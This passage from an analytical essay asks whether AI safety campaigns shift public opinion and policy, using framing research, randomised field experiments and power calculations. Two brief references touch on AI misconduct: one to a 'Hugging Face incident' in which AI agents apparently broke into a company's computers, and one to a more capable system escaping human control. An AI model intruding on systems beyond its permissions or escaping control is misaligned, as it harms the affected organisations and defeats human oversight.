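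The launch of Leading the Future could also explain the peak. The super PAC started in the same week as the Raine lawsuit, with more than $100 million to spend on politicians who would resist regulation. News about it would give people a more direct reason to search for "AI regulation" than news about a boy's death. Students also return to school at about that time, and some may have searched for the term while writing essays about AI. A researcher could check whether the related searches that Google Trends lists as rising included Adam Raine's name or the super PAC's. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

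### Many causes in the same months

The same problem affects every campaign, because each one appeared in the middle of other news about AI:

| Period | Campaign | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | OpenAI released GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about AI, and Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over its use |
| August 2025 | Raine lawsuit and attorneys general's letter | OpenAI released GPT-5, and Leading the Future launched |
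| September and October 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the superintelligence statement | Parents testified to the Senate about chatbots, and Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts |
| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | The aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, disputes over data centres and the midterm campaign |

Some of these events happened at almost the same time. The parents testified on 16 September 2025, the day the book came out, so a poll that found more concern at the end of that month could not show whether the testimony or the book had caused it.

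Slower changes also make it harder to isolate the campaigns' effect on public opinion. In May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of Americans were strongly opposed, as Jones reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). This opposition could make people more hostile to AI companies even without safety campaigns. More people were also using AI. In the Fox News survey, 48% of voters used it at least monthly, up six points from six months earlier, and some of them will have formed their opinions from experience.

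Campaigners also choose when to launch, and a sensible organiser publishes an open letter when journalists are already writing about AI and the public is becoming uneasy. Concern would then tend to rise after the letter even if nobody had read it. Similarly, if concern stays flat after a campaign, that does not prove the campaign failed. Without it, concern might have fallen as people got used to the technology, which may be what happened in the year after the extinction statement.

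### How to isolate a campaign's effect

The best comparison would be between places that a campaign reached and similar places that it did not, with the choice made at random. Suppose campaigners run advertisements in 20 cities drawn by lot from a list of 40. Before the campaign, 20% of people in both groups name AI as one of their top issues. Afterwards, 27% do in the cities with advertisements and 24% in the others. The campaigners would be tempted to claim all seven points. But four of those points appeared where nobody saw the advertisements, so the estimated effect is

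$$(27 - 20) - (24 - 20) = 3$$

points. A product launch or an incident that made national news would affect both groups of cities and disappear in the subtraction.

The subtraction makes the estimate noisier, so it needs more interviews. To detect a true effect of four points on a question where about half of people agree, each group would need about 4,900 people in each round, double the number for a single comparison:

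$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 4 \times 0.25}{0.04^2} = 4{,}900$$

That makes 19,600 interviews. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce the number needed, while differences between cities would increase it. The interviews would be expensive for a charity, though not compared with the $21.3 million that the two networks spent on a single primary.

Political scientists have run experiments of this kind on other subjects. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomised when and how heavily Texas governor Rick Perry's advertisements ran in different parts of the state, with his agreement. The advertisements clearly raised support for him, but most of the effect was gone within about a week. A campaign that measured its success on the night of a broadcast would have badly overestimated the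 lasting effect.

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) tested how news coverage affects public discussion. The researchers persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on an agreed subject in one of two weeks, chosen at random. Over the week, the stories added social media posts on the subject equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume. This is closer to what AI campaigners want to know than a survey result, because it measures what people post publicly. However, none of the subjects was AI, and posting about an issue is easier than voting on it.

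No one appears to have published a field experiment on a campaign about AI risk. The Bores primary may be the closest thing to a natural experiment, since the networks spent so much on a single congressional district. If researchers had surveyed people there and in neighbouring districts about AI before and after, they could have tested his claim that the spending raised the issue. The comparison would have been imperfect, because New York's districts share television stations and newspapers, and a candidate known for an AI bill would have drawn some attention to AI even without the spending. Campaigners who buy their own advertising could avoid the second problem by choosing at random where it runs first.

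## Whether framing effects found elsewhere hold for AI

Nobody has yet followed an AI campaign from its message to a vote, so campaigners borrow most of what they believe about framing from research on other subjects. The borrowing rests on four premises:

1. Framing effects in other fields are real and large enough to matter.
2. AI resembles those fields in the respects that produce the effects.
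3. The effects survive time and opposing messages.
4. When opinions change, public attention and policy follow.

All four have to hold. A message about children could work as well as the best health messages and still achieve little if parents had forgotten it by the time a bill came to a vote or legislators didn't care what parents thought.

### How large the effects are elsewhere

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and a negligible effect on behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people encountered competing frames.

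By the usual convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation and a small one about a fifth. Suppose half the public supports a law, and support depends on an underlying attitude that follows a normal curve. A medium effect would raise support from 50% to 69%, and a small one to 58%. A rise to 54%, which most campaigns would welcome, is only a tenth of a standard deviation.

Climate change is a harder test of framing than most subjects because people have argued about it for decades. Bernauer and McGrath gave nearly 1,700 Americans texts that justified climate policy by the risks it would reduce, or by its benefits for the economy, communities or health. They measured support for policies, willingness to change one's own behaviour and willingness to get involved as a citizen. None of the alternatives did significantly better than the climate risk argument on any measure. They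 based some of the wording on a 2012 study by Bain and colleagues that had moved climate sceptics, but did not reproduce its result. Among people who thought climate change wasn't serious, the largest estimated effects on policy support were negative, though not statistically significant.

Climate Home News concluded from Bernauer and McGrath's study that people hoping to reframe climate policy "shouldn't bother". Bernauer and McGrath's own advice was similar, because they thought time, money and public attention were too scarce to spend on frames of doubtful value. But they compared one justification with another, so their results don't show that the argument from risk fails to persuade. They also had only a few hundred readers for each text, so they could have missed differences smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. If framing works the same way for AI as for climate change,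 a campaigner for an AI testing law would win about as much support by talking about jobs or children as by talking about the danger that worries them.

The 63-country climate test had far more people, about 5,000 for each of its eleven interventions. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the best intervention depended on what they measured:

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change |
|---|---|---|
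| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Tedious work that paid for planting trees | None | No increase, and several interventions reduced it |

Frames in other fields change what people say they think, sometimes by a good deal, but seldom change what they do. For example, the message that the largest number of people said they would share was the one that made them feel worst, and it did not increase tree planting. Some interventions may have reduced tree planting because taking part in them had worn out people's patience.

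### Where AI differs

The usual reason to expect larger effects on AI is that people have thought about it less. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) treats a survey answer as roughly the average of the considerations that come to a person's mind. Suppose a woman has $k$ considerations about a testing law, which average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a message adds one worth 9. Her answer rises by

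$$\frac{5k + 9}{k + 1} - 5 = \frac{4}{k + 1}$$

points. If she had only one consideration before, it rises by 2 points. If she had 15, it rises by a quarter of a point. Few people have ever wondered who should test an AI model, so most of the public should be near the first case. Bernauer and McGrath allowed for this when they wrote that people who know little about an issue, or have weak or ambivalent views on it, might be an exception to their finding.

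There are two problems with this. People who pay no attention to politics may not take in the message at all, as Slothuus found with welfare. And people who have never thought about a law can still favour it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% already favoured independent safety standards, so a frame can't add much support, although it might make those people care more or keep their support when an opponent mentions the cost.

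The experiments so far don't suggest that the public is unusually easy to sway on AI. Answers typically have a standard deviation of about 1 point on a five-point scale and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. On that assumption, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised belief in AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about 0.25 standard deviations, and Palm and colleagues' article on everyday risks raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by about 0.14. Effects of that size would be unremarkable on any other political subject.

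AI also differs from climate change and nuclear war in that people use it. The Common Cause Foundation's *Is reframing climate change a waste of time?* takes up Crompton's point about health services and argues that such daily experience shapes support for climate policy more than climate messages do. The foundation continues his work, so it has a stake in this conclusion, but the point is plausible and applies even more directly to AI. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day can judge a claim that chatbots are dangerous against hundreds of her own conversations, but she can't learn from them whether a more capable system would escape human control. Campaigners may therefore have less room to shape opinion on everyday harms than on catastrophe, where people have to rely on what others tell them.

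Campaigners warning of an AI catastrophe, though, cannot cite a past disaster comparable to Hiroshima. They can cite only near misses such as the Hugging Face incident, and people disagree about what a near miss proves.

The strangest difference between AI and climate change is that AI developers themselves warn of the risks. Much of the research on climate messages deals with opponents who deny the problem. The heads of the leading AI companies admit it, and they usually justify carrying on by arguing that someone less careful would otherwise build the technology first. Climate research on answering denial therefore gives campaigners little help in answering that argument.

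These differences don't all push in the same direction, and nobody has measured how much each one matters. The safest findings to apply to AI are probably those about how people respond to messages in general, such as the finding that a message changes stated opinion more than behaviour. Findings about which topic or value works best are much riskier to apply, because they depend on what people already believe about the subject.

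### How a result goes out of date

An experiment on AI from 2022 or 2023 has a similar problem, because the public it studied has since changed. FrameWorks finished its surveys in March 2023, when many Americans had never used a chatbot. A woman who had one consideration about AI then might have seven now, from the news, her job and her children's homework. By the formula above, a message that would have moved her by 2 points then would move her by half a point now, because it is a smaller share of what she knows.

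Control groups also now include more people who have already seen the frame in the news, so a weak result in 2026 may mean either that the frame has no effect or that it worked so well that almost everyone has already heard it.

Opinions can also divide along party lines over time. *A Widening Gap* (Dunlap and McCright, 2008) shows this with Gallup polls on global warming. In the late 1990s, a little under half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Messages that worked equally well on both parties in 1997 would not have done so a decade later.

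After that, a frame may push people further towards the side their party attachment already favours, whichever way the frame points. Bechtel and colleagues (2015) found this effect for both frames and party cues in *Reality Bites*, a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Immigration was far more familiar to Swiss voters than AI testing is to Americans, and one referendum can't show when an issue reaches that stage. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans on how much AI matters to their vote suggests that opinion on AI has started to move towards it.

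Events can make a result obsolete even if opinions remain weakly held. Since the Hugging Face incident, a warning that AI agents might break into a company's computers describes something that has already happened, so its 2023 rank would be a poor guide to how it would do now. An old ranking of topics should therefore be treated as a list of candidates to retest. A finding that people remember little of a message after a month should last longer, because it depends less on the state of the technology.

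### When the other side replies

Most of the experiments on AI gave people one side's message. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when people hear both sides. One topic was a proposal to limit the growth of cities. They had people rate possible frames, then chose two strong ones and two weak ones. The strong frames were that the limits would preserve open space and that they would impose economic costs. The weak frames were that the limits would build stronger communities and that voters weren't competent to decide the matter. Participants then read different combinations of these frames, some with a frame repeated.

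Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out, leaving opinion near that of people who had read neither. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion usually moved toward the strong one, and repeating the weak one did not change this. Reading a weak frame beside a strong opposing one sometimes pushed people away from the weak frame's position, perhaps because the contrast made it look feeble.

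AI campaigners should therefore test a message alongside the counterargument it will face. A warning about lost jobs may work well alone but badly next to the claim that China will otherwise take those jobs. The consent argument might remain more persuasive, since beating China doesn't address the complaint that nobody asked the public, but this is an untested guess.

If opponents are already advertising, a frame that only returns opinion to where it started is still useful. An experiment would miss this effect if it compared people who saw both frames only with people who saw neither. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) also found that people who heard both sides of an issue were more likely to choose the position that fitted their own principles, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that framing reduces democracy to a contest of slogans.

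### A few weeks later

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman tested whether the timing of messages matters, using experiments on city growth and on the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. When people read opposing messages together, the messages again cancelled each other out. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who judged each argument as they read it formed an opinion early and tended to keep it.

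If most voters behave like the majority here, the side that speaks last before a vote has an advantage, and that will often be the side with more money. A campaigner can counter this by repeating her message, or by getting people to work out what they think instead of only reading. For this reason, an hour of questions and answers, like the one Soares held at Harvard, might produce a more durable opinion than an advertisement, though nobody surveyed that audience again.

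Some effects last for weeks. In *Getting Real* (2011), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese could still detect the effects of a news frame after two weeks, most clearly in people with a moderate knowledge of politics. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found that much of the change in readers' views remained after a month. The op-eds contained several hundred words of argument and fact, while Governor Perry's television advertisements, which lost most of their effect within about a week, contained very little of either. This comparison is loose because the studies differ in many other ways, but it gives some reason to hope that messages which teach people something about AI will have longer-lasting effects than those that only change the emphasis.

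Even moderate losses add up. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a message raises support for a law by 8 points among those who see it. An opponent's reply removes half the gain, half of what remains fades within a month, and the campaign reaches three adults in ten. Across the whole public, the gain is

$$8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

points, which no ordinary poll would detect. Repetition and wider reach would improve this figure, and they are largely a matter of money.

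### Attention

A gain in support may not bring more attention, and attention may depend on things other than framing. For a study published in 1982, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder had people watch television news every day for a week. The researchers had secretly added stories on a chosen problem to the broadcasts. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in America's defences came to rank defence as a more important national problem, while other viewers did not.

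The experiment suggests that people judge a problem's importance partly by how often they hear about it, although the groups were small and few people now watch one evening broadcast a day. A mediocre frame that produces a story every day may raise an issue's salience more than an excellent one that appears once. This would help explain why so few people still name AI in answer to Gallup's open-ended question. Most people hear much more about prices than about AI, and they also experience prices directly whenever they buy something.

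### Whether governments follow opinion

Paul Burstein reviewed several decades of research in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) and concluded that opinion substantially affects policy, and more so when the issue is salient. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion from 39 policies across the American states. State policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, but more often on salient issues.

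Such studies mostly compare issues with each other, so they can't prove that raising an issue's salience would change the law. Politicians who already intend to act can make an issue salient themselves. Better evidence that public opinion can affect legislators' votes comes from a New Mexico experiment that Daniel Butler and David Nickerson describe in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). They surveyed people on how the state should use a budget surplus and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Some of the others had apparently misjudged public opinion rather than ignored it.

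The case against relying on public opinion is strongest for technical issues that get little public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in several rich countries. When voters weren't paying attention, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because they had expertise and lobbyists, and politicians had nothing to fear from voters. Their advantage shrank when the public took an interest. An AI testing law has many clauses of the kind those managers were good at shaping, such as those defining who counts as independent and what a company must do after a failed test. A campaign could therefore win public support for testing while companies still get their way on all of these clauses.

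Gilens and Page found in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) that, across 1,779 proposed policy changes, rich Americans and organised business groups had substantial influence and average citizens had almost none. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of those proposals, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. Average citizens may therefore often get what they want because richer people want it too. This makes Gilens and Page's finding less worrying for a popular AI law, unless rich people and the public come to disagree about AI.

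Organised interests can also fight each other. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the proposed ban on state AI regulation, few Americans thought of AI as a leading national problem. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had lobbied against the ban, and the technology companies that supported it lost. An AI safety group may be able to win a similar vote by finding allies, without making AI an election issue.

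Framing changes opinions most when an issue is new and not yet prominent, but politicians pay most attention to public opinion when an issue is prominent. By the time voters care enough about AI to worry a senator, most of them may have adopted their party's position, as Swiss voters did in the referendum. Campaigners have only a limited period in which both conditions partly hold, and no one knows how long it will last for AI.

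### A study of the whole chain

Bernauer and McGrath called for experiments that test frames against counter-frames and combine several frames at once. An AI version could use the testing bill and divide people into five groups. Four groups would each read a message about a different topic (jobs, children, consent or catastrophe), and each message would have versions by several writers. A control group would read an article of the same length about something else. All five groups would also read the neutral description of the bill.

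The researchers would then randomly divide each group into three. One part would hear nothing more, another would immediately read the argument about beating China, and the third would read it a week later. Four weeks after the start, the researchers would contact everyone again and ask them to name the most important problem facing the country. Only then would they mention AI and ask about the bill. Finally, they would offer people the chance to write to their representative, and would count the messages sent.

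The last measure decides the size of the study, because few people write to politicians. If 2% of the control group would do so and a good message raised this to 3%, detecting the difference in 80% of attempts would take

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.03 \times 0.97)}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

people in each of the 15 groups, or 57,000 who complete the follow-up. This is close to the size of the 63-country climate test. A charity could start with two messages and a control group, each with and without an immediate reply, which would need about 22,800 people. The researchers would also have to check that no message made people more likely to drop out, since those who stay for a month may be the ones who already cared.

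Even the larger study would not show how representatives respond to the messages they receive. To test that, researchers could copy the New Mexico experiment and send district results to half of the legislators, using only participants who had read none of the campaign messages. The larger study would include 11,400 such participants, or about 26 for each of the 435 districts in the House of Representatives, which is far too few. Using a bill in one state legislature would be more practical. Repeating a smaller version every six months with new participants would also show how quickly the results go out of date.
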